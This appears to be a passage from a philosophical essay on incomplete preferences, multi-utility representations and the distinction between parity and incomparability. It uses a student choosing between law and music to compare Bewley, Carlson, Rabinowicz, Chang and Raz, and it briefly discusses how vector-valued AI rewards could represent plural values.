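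The continuity axiom here differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which an agent with preference gaps can violate because there may be no lottery over a better and a worse option that is exactly as good as the one in between. Suppose the student is offered a probability p of a top legal career, with scores (20, 0), and otherwise a failed career, with scores (0, 0). She prefers the top legal career to music and music to failure. When p is 1/3 or less, she prefers music to the lottery, and when p is 3/4 or more, she prefers the lottery. For every value in between, the two are unranked, and no value of p makes her indifferent. The usual procedure for measuring utility gives a single number for an agent with complete preferences, but here it gives an interval from 1/3 to 3/4.

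Representing her preferences by interval-valued utilities would lose information. A slightly better musical career, with scores (0, 10.5), has an interval from 0.35 to about 0.79, which overlaps with the original's. The overlap would leave the two musical careers unranked, although the student clearly prefers the better one. A set of utility functions ranks them correctly because it compares the careers at one weight at a time.

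### How far the set is unique

A complete agent's utility function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. With a set U of utility functions, we can change the zero and unit of each function separately, and we can add any weighted average of functions in the set, or any limit of such averages, without changing the preferences. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, states that two sets U and V represent the same preferences if and only if ⟨U⟩ = ⟨V⟩, where ⟨U⟩ is the smallest closed convex cone that contains every function in U and every constant function.

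The two functions with weights 0.4 and 0.6 therefore represent the student's preferences just as well as the infinitely many functions in between. So the number of functions in a representation doesn't show how many values a person has. The functions also don't have to measure individual values. Each of these two combines security and artistic expression. Someone else might care about two different things, on which careers score 0.4a + 0.6b and 0.6a + 0.4b, and have no view about how to weigh them. That person would have the same preferences between careers as the student.

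The example assumed that every function in the set is a weighted sum of the scores. A theorem about groups by Danan and colleagues gives some support for this. Suppose that several individuals and a society all have preferences that satisfy the three axioms, that each individual's preferences are complete, and that society regards p as at least as good as q whenever every individual does. Then every utility function in society's set is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions, up to a constant, and no weight is negative. If we read the individuals as values and society as one person, the theorem implies that a person who follows her values whenever they all agree must be using some range of weights, though it doesn't determine how wide the range is. This reading assumes that each value ranks lotteries by expected score, which is questionable for fairness, since giving two people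 an equal chance of a kidney may be fairer than giving it to either of them outright.

Different situations can lead to the same set of functions. Leonetti describes the functions as the tastes a person might turn out to have in future, or as the utilities of several agents who make up one decision maker. Danan and colleagues add that an observer may have only partial knowledge of preferences that are in fact complete. The theorem does not determine which of these applies, so pluralists need an independent reason to think that a person's set contains several functions because her values conflict, rather than because an observer has asked her too few questions.

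### Limits of the theorem

With finitely many outcomes, the theorem holds under fairly weak continuity assumptions. McCarthy and colleagues studied the case of infinitely many outcomes, using an axiom called mixture continuity. Suppose an agent prefers every mixture of x and y to z, as long as the mixture contains some x. Mixture continuity then requires that y be at least as good as z. All preferences with a multi-utility representation satisfy this axiom, which raises the question of whether mixture continuity and independence together guarantee such a representation.

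The two axioms guarantee a multi-utility representation only if the space of lotteries has countable dimension, which roughly means that the outcomes can be put in a list, even an infinite one. On every space of uncountable dimension, McCarthy and colleagues found preferences that satisfy both axioms but have no such representation. Leonetti found something similar for lotteries with finitely many possible prizes, using a continuity condition stated in terms of sequences. In that setting, the representation theorem holds exactly when the set of outcomes is countable, so it fails if, for instance, a prize can be any real number between 0 and 1. This answered a question that Dubra and colleagues had left open. Their own theorem covers many uncountable sets of outcomes because it uses a stronger form of continuity.

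McCarthy and colleagues also found an extra axiom, countable domination, that restores the representation. It requires a countable list of ranked pairs such that the difference in value within any ranked pair is at most a finite multiple of the difference within some pair on the list. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they leave open whether a certain stronger form of continuity would suffice by itself.

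None of this is a serious problem for pluralists, because their examples involve a handful of careers or policies, and the exceptions are elaborate constructions in infinite-dimensional spaces. The axioms that all these theorems share deserve more attention. McCarthy and colleagues consider independence plausible as a standard for choices under uncertainty, but they don't think it holds for mixtures in general. For example, people may prefer coffee, milk and sugar in particular proportions. People's preferences may also violate transitivity. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports experimental data in which departures from completeness and transitivity appear together, and notes that nobody has yet developed a model of the standard kind that allows for both.

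### Bewley's sets of probabilities

The economist Frank Knight distinguished in 1921 between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they do not. The distinction matters little in standard decision theory because the theory assigns an exact subjective probability to every event. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, which first circulated in 1986, formalizes Knight's idea by dropping completeness.

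In Bewley's theory there is a finite set of states of the world, and the decision maker does not know which of them is the actual one. An option assigns a lottery over consequences to each state. Strict preference is transitive, continuous and satisfies independence. An option that is at least as good in every state and better in one is better overall, and the decision maker has the same preferences over lotteries whichever state is actual. Bewley also assumes that preferences are complete once the state is known. From these assumptions, together with some technical ones, he proves that there are a single utility function u and a closed convex set Π of probability distributions over states such that

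f ≻ g if and only if Σ π(s)u(f(s)) > Σ π(s)u(g(s)) for every π in Π,

where the sums run over the states s, and u(f(s)) is the expected utility of the lottery that f assigns to s. The decision maker must therefore expect more from f than from g on every probability distribution in the set. All the distributions agree about events whose probability is objectively known, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory still applies to those. Preferences are complete exactly when Π contains a single distribution. Bewley does not regard this theorem as original, and credits Aumann and others with the essentials. His own contribution is an assumption of inertia, that people give up the status quo only for something they prefer.

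Suppose a bet pays 10 if event E occurs and nothing otherwise, with payoffs measured in utility. If the probability of E may be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the bet is worth between 4 and 6, so it is unranked against a sure 5. Raising the prize to 10.5 makes the bet better, but it is then worth between 4.2 and 6.3 and is still unranked against the sure 5. The decision maker prefers the bet only when the prize exceeds 12.5, because 0.4 × 12.5 = 5.

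This closely resembles the choice of careers, and a small change makes the arithmetic identical. Suppose one bet pays 10 if E occurs and another pays 10 if E does not occur. Their payoffs in the two states are (10, 0) and (0, 10), the same as the scores of law and music, with the probability of E in place of the weight on security. We therefore cannot tell from the small improvement pattern alone whether a gap in preferences comes from a conflict of values or from uncertainty about the facts.

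Learning more can settle the choice between the bet and the sure 5, but not the student's choice between law and music. If the decision maker finds out that E has occurred, the bet is worth 10 and she prefers it to the sure 5. If she finds out that E has not occurred, she prefers the sure 5. Bewley's assumption that preferences are complete once the state is known guarantees that any such discovery lets her compare the options. The student already knows how law and music score on both values, and she cannot learn how to weigh those values by finding out that some event has occurred.

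Bewley's theory cannot leave two careers unranked if the outcome of each is certain. If law leads to the same outcome in every state, every probability distribution in Π gives it the same expected utility, because the probabilities add up to 1. The same is true of music. The decision maker must then prefer one career or regard them as equal in utility, and if they are equal, the slightest improvement to law would make her prefer it.

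Someone might try to avoid this by treating the correct weight on security as an unknown fact. In one state of the world the correct weight is 0.4, in another it is 0.6, and the student has no exact probability for either. Bewley does not allow her preferences between careers to differ from state to state, so we would have to redescribe each career as an amount of overall goodness that varies with the state. The formula then reproduces her preferences. But this version assumes that there is a correct weight the student does not know, which is the ignorance account of hard cases. A pluralist who denies that any one weight is correct cannot accept that account.

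So Bewley's theory alone does not model plural values. It does explain some of the hesitation people feel about careers, since a student may not know whether she would find clients or whether audiences would like her playing, but hesitation of that kind is not evidence for pluralism.

### Indecisiveness in beliefs and in tastes

Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, distinguish indecisiveness in beliefs from indecisiveness in tastes. Bewley's model captures indecisiveness in beliefs with one utility function and many probability distributions. For indecisiveness in tastes, they use a model with one probability distribution and many utility functions, and they identify the axioms that characterise it. They also show that, given independence and continuity, preferences fit one of these two models if and only if they satisfy a condition called partial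 completeness. All the gaps in such preferences come from beliefs, or all of them come from tastes.

Economists use "taste" for everything that a utility function represents, including moral convictions, so the word is slightly misleading. Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, give an example that is hardly a matter of taste in the ordinary sense. A patient can choose between a treatment that should add 20 years of life at 70% quality and one that should add 15 years at 90% quality. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 for the first and 13.5 for the second, but the patient may well have no clear preference, and a guarantee of each treatment's result would not help her decide.

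Many real decisions involve both kinds of indecisiveness, and *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences* (Galaabaatar and Karni, 2013) develops a theory that allows for both. In its simplest version, the decision maker prefers f to g when f has the higher expected utility for every combination of a probability distribution from one set and a utility function from another. This version reduces to Bewley's model when there is only one utility function, and to a model of incomplete tastes when there is only one probability distribution.

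Karni and Vierø use this version to measure incomplete beliefs and incomplete tastes separately. To measure incomplete beliefs about an event, they compare a bet on the event with lotteries that offer the same prizes at known probabilities, and find the range of probabilities over which the decision maker does not rank the two. For the bet on E this range runs from 0.4 to 0.6, so the measure is 0.2. They prove that the measure does not depend on the prizes or the utility functions. To measure incomplete tastes, they take a lottery with known probabilities and find the range of certain payments that the decision maker does not rank against it. For someone who fits Bewley's model, this range is a single amount.

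Even incompleteness in tastes need not come from plural values. Suppose a person cares only about money but has not decided how much risk to accept. She may be unable to rank a sure £40 against an even chance of £100, and we would need several utility functions to represent her preferences. *Optimal Consumption--Investment Problems under Time-Varying Incomplete Preferences* (2023) models investors with imprecise tastes in this way. So although conflicting values without settled weights lead to a set of utility functions, we cannot infer conflicting values from such a set.

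### Dominance and lexicographic priority

Designers of AI systems often record the scores on each value as a vector. Whether a vector-valued reward allows for preference gaps depends on the rule for comparing vectors, and two common rules give opposite results.

Pareto dominance is a multi-utility representation whose two functions are the scores, and it amounts to allowing any weight on security from 0 to 1. It leaves law and music unranked, and would do so even if law's security score rose to a million, because music would still be ahead on artistic expression. Few people's preferences are that incomplete. The student's narrower range of weights makes the two careers comparable once law's security score reaches 15, but it requires her to have some idea of how the two values compare.

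A lexicographic rule compares the careers on the most important value first and considers the next value only if there is a tie. If security comes first, the student prefers law to music, and she would still do so if law scored only 0.001 on security. The rule needs no exchange rate between the values, yet it ranks every pair of different vectors.

| Rule | Law (10, 0) and music (0, 10) | Law (10.5, 0) and music | Law (16, 0) and music |
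|---|---|---|---|
| Single weight of 0.5 | Indifferent | Law preferred | Law preferred |
| Weights from 0.4 to 0.6 | Unranked | Unranked | Law preferred |
| Pareto dominance | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked |
| Lexicographic, security first | Law preferred | Law preferred | Law preferred |

A lexicographic ordering satisfies independence but violates continuity. Suppose music scores (0, 10), where the first number is security, and a lottery gives some chance of a career scoring (1, 0) and otherwise leads to failure, (0, 0). However small that chance is, the lottery has a higher expected security score, so the ordering ranks it above music. Mixture continuity would then require failure itself to be at least as good as music, but the ordering ranks failure below music. As McCarthy and colleagues point out, even the weaker continuity axiom that Aumann used excludes such orderings.

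For this reason, no single utility function can represent lexicographic preferences over lotteries, although a utility function can give the same ranking when there is no risk. If all scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, the formula 11a + b ranks careers just as the lexicographic rule does, because one extra point of security outweighs any difference in artistic expression. But under this formula, a 1% chance of one extra point of security is worth 0.11, while a certain extra point of artistic expression is worth 1. The lexicographic rule ranks the 1% chance higher.

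Some pluralists think that certain values, such as basic rights, always take priority. They may find a lexicographic ordering attractive, and they can use it to reject a common scale. A lexicographic ordering cannot represent Raz's careers, because neither value takes priority there and the student has no ranking at all. The two approaches can be combined, for instance by giving basic rights strict priority and applying a range of weights to everything else. The resulting ordering leaves some pairs of options unranked, but because it violates continuity, no set of real-valued utility functions of the kind in Dubra and colleagues' theorem can represent it.

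## Whether an incomplete ordering can express parity

The student's range of weights leaves law and music unranked. The ordering is the same whether the two careers are on a par, as Chang holds, or incomparable, as Raz holds, so it does not show which view is correct.

Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, thinks the distinction matters for AI. She accepts that some of the most sophisticated designs allow for uncertainty, indeterminacy and "incompleteness/incomparability", but says that current design makes no room for hard choices, meaning choices between options on a par. In her view, an agent may flip a coin between incomparable options, because they lie outside the scope of rational choice. When options are on a par, the relation between them never justifies a coin flip, though saving time might be a separate reason for one. Chang repeats the underlying claim in a Cherwell interview, *Ruth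 Chang* (2026), saying that ethics, law and economics all wrongly assume that only three relations can hold between values. According to Oxford's Faculty of Law, in *The Parity Model*, she now has a public grant to develop a model of parity for AI systems.

Chang is right that a gap in the ordering alone omits something. But her phrase "incompleteness/incomparability" treats a gap as meaning that two options are incomparable, which the mathematics doesn't require. Her coin test is also disputable. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) describes a choice between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona that has the same structure as a momentous hard choice, yet tossing a coin seems entirely appropriate. Chang could answer that the low stakes give the traveller a separate reason not to deliberate. A way to distinguish parity from incomparability without relying on intuitions about coins would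 help.

### Defining parity by "better than"

Chang explains parity by analogy with distance. London and Glasgow are 345 air miles apart, and that distance favours neither city. She suggests that two items on a par likewise differ in value by some amount, but the difference favours neither. Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, replies that distance is a relation between two cities, not something one city has more of. If the difference between two items on a par is not a difference in how good they are, it must be a difference in the kind of value they have, which sounds like incomparability.

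Carlson therefore tries to define parity using only the relation "better than", written ≻, which he assumes to be transitive and asymmetric. He first defines "almost better than", written ⋟:

A ⋟ B if and only if A ⊁ B and either (i) for every C, if C ≻ A then C ≻ B, or (ii) for every C, if B ≻ C then A ≻ C.

In words, A is not better than B, but anything better than A is better than B, or anything worse than B is worse than A. He then defines parity, written ∼:

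A ∼ B if and only if A ⊁ B, B ⊁ A, and there is some C such that (C ≻ A and C ⋟ B) or (C ≻ B and C ⋟ A) or (A ≻ C and B ⋟ C) or (B ≻ C and A ⋟ C).

Two items are on a par when neither is better and we can improve one until it is almost better than the other, or worsen one until the other is almost better than it. Carlson defends this definition with six premises.

1. Items on a par are not better, worse or equally good.
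2. If exactly the same things are better than A and B, and exactly the same things are worse, A and B are not on a par.
3. If A and B are on a par, something is better than everything that is better than just one of them, or something is worse than everything that is worse than just one of them.
4. Between any two ranked items there are only finitely many steps. Where value varies continuously, we can group items into narrow bands.
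5. If A ∼ B, then A and B are comparable.
6. If A and B are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good, they are on a par.

Premises 1 to 4 imply that all pairs on a par satisfy the definition, and the last two imply that only pairs on a par do. Premise 5 depends on Chang's chaining argument. Suppose C is almost better than B because every improvement on C is better than B. Any such improvement is comparable with B, and C differs from it only slightly, so C should be comparable with B too. By the same reasoning, so should each item on the way down from C to A. Carlson thinks his version of the first step is stronger than Chang's, because it does not matter in which respect we improve C. But he concedes that premise 5 has no obvious defence if chaining fails. So anyone persuaded by Elson that chaining is a sorites can accept the definition as a description of a pattern,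 but not as a test of comparability.

### Testing the definition on law and music

Let the possible careers be all those with whole-number scores of zero or more, and let the weight on security run from 0.4 to 0.6 as before. A legal career scoring (14, 0) is better than law at (10, 0). It is not better than music, because at w = 0.4 it is worth 5.6 and music is worth 6. But every career better than (14, 0), such as (15, 0) or (14, 1), is also better than music. So (14, 0) is almost better than music, and law and music are on a par.

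Widening the range of weights does not change this verdict. With weights from 0.1 to 0.9, the career that is almost better than music scores (89, 0). Under Pareto dominance no legal career is better than music, but we can work downwards instead. A legal career scoring (1, 0) is worse than law, and music is not better than it. The only career worse than it is complete failure, (0, 0), which is also worse than music. Law and music are therefore still on a par. By the same reasoning, music is on a par with a legal career that has a security score of a million, which is hard to reconcile with Chang's description of options on a par as being in the same neighbourhood of value.

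Nearly every unranked pair in an ordering of this kind meets Carlson's definition of parity. In a finite ordering, the only unranked pairs that fail are those where exactly the same options are better than both members and exactly the same options are worse than both. To see why the rest pass, suppose A and B are unranked and some option is better than A but not better than B. Among all such options, take one that none of the others is better than. Anything better than it must also be better than B, so it is almost better than B, and A and B are on a par. The same argument works for options worse than one but not the other. Carlson intends his definition to cover all possible bearers of value, so this is not an objection to him. But a system that stores a finite list of options could not use his definition to separate parity from incomparability.

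Law and music are incomparable only if the ordering contains careers that can be improved endlessly without becoming better than music. It does if scores can fall below zero without limit. If a career is better than law but not better than music, we can raise its security score by 3 and lower its artistic score by 2. Its worth then stays the same at w = 0.4 and increases at every higher weight. The new career is better than the old one but still not better than music, and we can repeat the step forever. No career is therefore almost better than music in the way the definition requires. The other clauses fail for similar reasons, so law and music are incomparable, as is every other unranked pair.

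This result is odd because whether two ordinary careers are comparable should not depend on whether some possible careers have immensely negative scores. It also conflicts with chaining. Music is better than a legal career scoring (6, 0), and a series of small raises leads from there to law, so by Chang's reasoning law and music are comparable. Someone who accepts chaining would have to give up premise 3 for such orderings. Carlson shows that parity could in principle be defined without a new relation, but in this example his definition describes the whole range of possible careers more than the two being compared.

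### Parity as permission to prefer either

Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, instead develops an idea of the philosopher Joshua Gert. On an old view of value, to be good is to be something that people ought to favour. On this view, law is better than music if rationality requires us to prefer law, and the two are equally good if it requires us to be indifferent. Rationality can also permit an attitude without requiring it. Two options are on a par when it is permissible to prefer either one to the other.

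A person can have four attitudes to a pair of options A and B: preferring A, preferring B, being indifferent, or having a gap. At least one must be permissible, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible combinations of permissible attitudes. Each combination is a possible value relation, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Rabinowicz regards them only as logical possibilities.

| Relation between A and B | Permissible attitudes |
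|---|---|
| A is better | Only preferring A |
| Equally good | Only indifference |
| On a par | Preferring A and preferring B, with or without indifference or a gap |
| Incomparable | Only a gap |

This account separates parity from incomparability by using a set of orderings instead of one. When two careers are on a par, the permissible orderings rank them differently, whereas when they are incomparable, no permissible ordering ranks them. The difference disappears if we keep only the preferences that all the orderings share, because the careers are then unranked in both cases.

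A multi-utility representation is a set of this kind in which every member is complete. If we read its utility functions as permissible preferences, every unranked pair is on a par and none is incomparable. Chang's complaint about AI design would then be backwards, since the standard mathematics of incomplete preferences could represent parity but not incomparability. To represent both, we would need a set whose members are incomplete. That may seldom be necessary. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, think that incomparability clearly holds between, say, a person and a state of affairs, but doubt whether it ever holds between things of the same category.

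On Rabinowicz's account, plural values also do not imply that any particular person has preference gaps. If careers in law and music are on a par, one student can firmly prefer law and another music without either making a mistake. A scalar reward could represent each student's preferences perfectly and still misrepresent the value of the careers, because it would leave out that the opposite preference was also permissible.

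Chang does not accept that comparisons of value are claims about which preferences are fitting. *The Fitting-Attitude Analysis of Value Relations* (Rossi 2017) discusses a related objection, that preferring a career in law may involve judging it better. If so, someone who correctly judges the careers to be on a par cannot consistently prefer either. Rabinowicz originally avoided this by treating preferences as dispositions to choose. *Value Relations Revisited* (Rabinowicz 2012) instead treats a preference as a difference in how strongly a person favours two items. This seems a reasonable answer, since people often say that they favour one of two careers without thinking it better.

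Another objection, from Johan Gustafsson, is examined by Rossi (2015) in *Value and Preference Relations*. Gustafsson holds that every value relation should have a corresponding preference relation, but Rabinowicz recognises parity among values and no matching attitude among preferences. Gustafsson points out that the small improvement argument began as an argument about preference, and that Chang herself has said we can have attitudes other than preferring one option, preferring the other or being indifferent. If her arguments for parity succeed for value, they should therefore also establish a fourth preference relation. An ordinary incomplete ordering would then fail to distinguish holding two careers on a par from having no attitude that compares them.

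Rossi replies that Gustafsson cannot both keep the symmetry and explain how several different preferences can be permissible, which Rabinowicz's account was meant to explain. On that account, to say that neither law nor music is better and that they are not equal is only to say that no single attitude is required. Gustafsson's argument for preferences may need the much stronger claim that preferring law, preferring music and being indifferent are all forbidden. Adding a symbol for preferential parity to an ordering would be uninformative without an explanation of how a person who holds two careers on a par differs, in judgment or in choice, from one who merely has a gap.

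### Degrees of commensurability

A set of orderings can also show how close an unranked pair is to being ranked. Hájek and Rabinowicz ask whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius, and find no answer. It is easier to favour Einstein over Chopin, easier still to favour him over Schumann, and there is no doubt that he ranks above Salieri. They propose to measure this closeness by the proportion of permissible orderings that rank Einstein higher. If nearly all do, they call Einstein "almost better", a phrase Carlson uses differently.

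Unlike "better", this relation is not transitive. Suppose there are three permissible orderings of four options, which from best to worst are C B A D, B A D C and A D C B. Two of the three rank B above A, two rank C above B, and two rank D above C, yet all three rank A above D. With 101 options in the same pattern, each would beat its predecessor on 99% of the orderings, and the last would still be worse than the first. Hájek and Rabinowicz use this to resist Parfit's argument that a huge population of people with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one of people with excellent lives. The argument proceeds through many populations, each larger and slightly worse off than the last, and they suggest that some steps that look like improvements are only almost improvements. *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle* (2024) calls the proposal a step forward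 but argues that it avoids Parfit's conclusion only with serious drawbacks, since a similar argument needs weaker assumptions.

In the student's case, if every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 counts equally, law ranks above music on 50% of the weights. Improving law slightly to (10.5, 0) raises this to 56%, and improving it to (14, 0) raises it to 92%. The improvement in the small improvement argument therefore has an effect, even though it does not produce a preference.

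But these percentages depend on more than the student's preferences. If we count exchange rates equally, with w/(1 − w) running from 2/3 to 3/2, the first figure becomes 60%. If we keep only the two functions at 0.4 and 0.6, which represent the same preferences as the full set, all three figures are 50%. Hájek and Rabinowicz accept that the measure has to come from something other than the preferences. They infer it from our judgments about how close various pairs are, and attach no importance to the exact numbers. A designer who wanted an AI system to report such degrees would have to obtain those judgments separately, because an incomplete ordering does not contain them.

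### One set, several readings

Hájek and Rabinowicz point out that their model would also work, unchanged, for philosophers who explain hard cases by vagueness. Broome would replace permissible preference orderings with acceptable ways to make "better" precise, and "almost better" with "almost determinately better". Hájek and Rabinowicz also suggest imagining a divided person as a jury, with one ordering for each juror. Wang adopts this picture for AI agents with several reward models, and contrasts it with uncertainty about a single correct weighting, which would also use a range of weights.

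| What each utility function stands for | What follows for law and music |
|---|---|
| A preference that it is permissible to have | They are on a par, and a person may prefer either |
| One of a person's conflicting perspectives | The person is torn and has no overall preference |
| An acceptable way to make "better" precise | One is better or they are equal, but it is indeterminate which |
| A guess at the one correct weighting | One is better or they are equal, but nobody knows which |

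All four readings produce the same rankings and gaps, so there is no mathematical reason to choose between them. Hájek and Rabinowicz prefer the first because they think values are what people ought to favour, and because people may reasonably weigh the relevant considerations differently. They add that the readings can be combined, since it may be vague which preferences are permissible.

They also describe a case of incommensurability without vagueness, to answer Dorr and colleagues' claim that ordinary comparatives never leave gaps. In an imaginary society, a person's standing depends only on the family tree. Ancestors stand higher than their descendants, and two people have equal standing only if they have the same ancestors. Most people in this society would be unranked relative to each other, although "ancestor" has no borderline cases. The example shows that a language could contain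 a comparative that leaves gaps without being vague, though it is not evidence about English.

### Exact rates of exchange

Pluralists may still object to the weightings inside the set. At w = 0.6, one point of security makes up for exactly 1.5 points of artistic expression, and a pluralist may say that no such rate exists. A 2021 New Statesman article argues that AI treats values like lengths or weights, although the pleasure of playing with a puppy and the joy of holding a newborn have no common unit. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang also rejects the view that differences in value can always be measured in units. Replacing one exact rate with infinitely many may seem a strange answer to this objection.

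The best answer is that nobody attributes any of these rates to the student. Her preferences are the starting point, and the multi-utility theorem shows only that some set of functions reproduces them. Hájek and Rabinowicz compare their own numbers to the colours on a map, which can show Australia in purple without implying that it is purple. This answer works well if the functions are just a device for recording preferences, but less well if each function is supposed to represent preferences that somebody could permissibly have, because that person would trade security for artistic expression at an exact rate.

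Rabinowicz's model avoids part of the difficulty because it requires only orderings, which need not come from fixed weights, so the importance of one consideration may depend on how an option does on others. But the ends of the range remain a problem. The student has no preference between music and a legal career scoring 14.99, but prefers a legal career scoring 15 to music, and few people's preferences change at such an exact point. The boundary becomes vague if it is vague which weights belong in the set. This is more realistic, but a pluralist who wants to describe people accurately then probably needs vagueness as well as gaps.

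### Better in one respect and worse in none

Weighted sums, Pareto dominance and the lexicographic rule all assume that if A is better than B on one dimension of value and at least as good on all the others, A is better overall. Hedden and Muñoz call this principle Strong Pareto in *Dimensions of Value*. Chang rejects it. She argues that more pleasure can make a life unbalanced and therefore worse, and that a murder-mystery epilogue might add a kind of literary merit to *Pride and Prejudice* while spoiling the novel. If she is right, an ordering could misrank even the pairs that look easiest to rank.

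Hedden and Muñoz reply that such examples leave out a dimension. Suppose one life scores 50 for pleasure and 50 for meaning, and another scores 100 and 50. If imbalance is bad, balance should have a score too, for instance minus twice the difference between the other two scores. The lives then score (50, 50, 0) and (100, 50, −100), and Strong Pareto no longer implies that the second is better. They treat cases of "too much" talent similarly, by scoring closeness to the ideal amount. They also reject the suggestion that two mildly insightful extra lines are too little to improve a novel, arguing that a tiny improvement is still an improvement.

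This defence succeeds partly by definition, since Hedden and Muñoz count something as a dimension only if overall value responds to it. A designer can't assume that the objectives in a reward vector are dimensions in this sense. If the vector lists pleasure and meaning but omits balance, Pareto dominance will rank the unbalanced life strictly higher, and adding preference gaps elsewhere will not correct the error.

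The principle also fails if we relax "at least as good on all the others" to "not worse on any". The two conditions are equivalent when every dimension is complete, but not when options can be unranked on a single dimension. Hedden and Muñoz take an example from Caspar Hare in which x is the welfare of a philosophy professor, y is the welfare of a journalist, and x+ is slightly better than x. Neither x nor x+ is better than, worse than or equal to y.

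| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | y | x+ | x |
| Person 2 | x | y | x+ |
| Person 3 | x+ | x | y |

A is better than B for person 3, B is better than C for person 1, and C is better than A for person 2. Each pair is unranked for the other two people. The relaxed principle ignores these gaps and therefore makes A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. To avoid the cycle, we have to let a gap on one dimension prevent an overall ranking.

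A vector-valued reward with one number for each person could not represent this example, because any numbers would rank the professor's welfare against the journalist's or make them equal. The pluralist objection to a single reward therefore also applies to each entry in the vector. Designers could split welfare into further dimensions or give each person a set of utility functions, but listing several objectives is not enough if any of them is itself plural.

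## Pluralist claims that a preference ordering does not record

Pluralists also make claims that are not mainly about ranking options. Some hold that refusing certain trades is part of having a friend, or that different goods call for different attitudes. Others point to the regret that can follow a good choice, or to people who settle a hard choice by committing to one option. For each claim, we can ask whether it gives reason to believe in preference gaps and whether a preference ordering could express it.

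### Selling a friend

Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, imagines that a billionaire offers her a million dollars to end her friendship with Eve. Most people would refuse and be indignant that anyone thought they might accept. Raz holds that both responses are part of friendship, and that someone who lacks them has some other kind of relationship. In his view, friendship and money are incomparable because of what friendship is, which philosophers call constitutive incommensurability.

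Raz accepts that people sometimes give up a friendship for money. Many will take a better-paid job far away even if it ends a friendship, and nobody is indignant at the suggestion. Raz thinks taking cash to stop seeing a friend is different because the two acts symbolise different things. Taking the cash shows a lack of respect for the friendship, whereas moving for work is one legitimate way to balance the parts of a life.

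A refusal can symbolise high regard for friendship only if it reflects some belief about how friendship and money compare. As Chang reconstructs the argument, Raz identifies this belief by elimination. Someone who thought friendship worse than money, or equal to it, would not hold it in high regard. Someone who thought it better should be willing to buy friends, which people also refuse to do. That leaves the belief that the two are incomparable. Raz concludes that only people who believe this can have friends, though someone who puts money first makes no mistake.

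A defender of preferences can avoid this conclusion by treating how goods are exchanged as part of the options. Suppose a person cares most about avoiding a direct exchange, then about having the friendship, and then about having the money. She will refuse both to sell a friend and to buy one, and her preferences are complete. Raz considers this ranking and accepts that it fits what people do. He objects that it misrepresents how they value the two goods, because anyone who ranks friendship above money must think that people who give up friendship for money act against reason, and most of us do not think that. Chang answers that, on Raz's own view, a valuation can hold for those who take part in friendship without binding everyone else. If the judgment that friendship and money are incomparable can be relative in this way, the judgment that friendship is better can be too.

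An incomplete ordering also fits the behaviour if we add Bewley's assumption that people give up the status quo only for something they prefer. When friendship and money are unranked, a person with either one will keep it. But the gap would have to persist whatever the sum, as gaps do under Pareto dominance, even if the sum were a single dollar. Chang finds it incredible that judging a friendship to be worth more than two packs of bubble gum could disqualify anyone from having friends. A gap does not explain the indignation either. Incomparability is symmetric, so people who believe friendship and money are incomparable do not thereby show more regard for friendship. Someone who finds careers in law and music incomparable is not insulted by the offer of a job in law.

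Chang suspects that the argument relies on another sense of "incomparable", as when people call a pianist's performance "incomparable" to mean that it is vastly better than the rest. She also doubts that people would always refuse to buy friends. A friendship cannot actually be bought, but a lonely yacht owner might gladly trade the yacht to God for a shared history with a friend.

Chang's objection about social convention is that Raz's premises, even if true, would establish only "a mere shadow of incomparability". According to Raz, shared conventions determine which responses friendship requires. Friendship and money are therefore incomparable for people who take part in the convention and may be comparable for everyone else, with no further fact about how the goods themselves compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open how serious the problem is, since there would still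 be no general way to resolve a conflict between money and companionship. The objection has less force against a claim about preferences, because one person's ordering can contain a gap that another's lacks. But an ordering cannot show that the gap is a condition of having friends rather than an ordinary fact about what someone likes.

In place of Raz's account, Chang proposes that a close friendship is "emphatically" better than a million dollars, meaning that it would remain better however much money we added. The claim is about particular goods, since a stilted acquaintance with the local butcher may be a friendship of sorts but is not worth more than a million dollars.

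An ordinary utility function can represent emphatic betterness without gaps or a lexicographic rule. If the friendship with Eve has a utility of 2, and the utility of money rises towards 1 without ever reaching it, no sum can outweigh the friendship. The function still allows some indirect exchanges, because a 10% risk of losing the friendship lowers expected utility by only 0.2, and a large enough raise could make up for that. But it treats a payment for dropping Eve exactly like a salary that has the same effect, unless the descriptions of the options distinguish them. Deciding which differences to include in those descriptions requires an understanding of friendship that the ordering does not contain.

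### Goods that call for different attitudes

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson holds that a good thing is, roughly, one that it is rational to value, and that people value things in many ways, including love, respect and awe. She also holds that if nobody has a good reason to compare the overall value of two goods, the statement that one is better is neither true nor false. She calls such goods incommensurable, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "indeterminate" would be more accurate, since incommensurability requires the statement to be false.

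Anderson says a comparison can lack a point in three ways, one of which is by being silly or boring, like a ranking of every artwork ever made. Chang replies that a comparison that seems silly in the abstract can matter in a particular choice. The judges of a youth art contest may have to compare doggerel with subway graffiti, and a charity may have to choose between funding a Bach concerto and exhibiting a Picasso nude. Artistic merit need not settle these decisions, but it is relevant to them. If we can imagine such a choice for every pair of goods, then no pair is incommensurable by Anderson's test.

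Anderson also thinks that people sensibly leave some choices to whim or mood, such as what to do on a leisurely Sunday afternoon. Chang answers that someone who is free to choose a dessert on a whim can still have a good reason to compare the desserts, for instance by their nutritional content. Even if there were no such reason, that would matter little, because incommensurability interests philosophers mainly where a rational choice has to rest on reasons.

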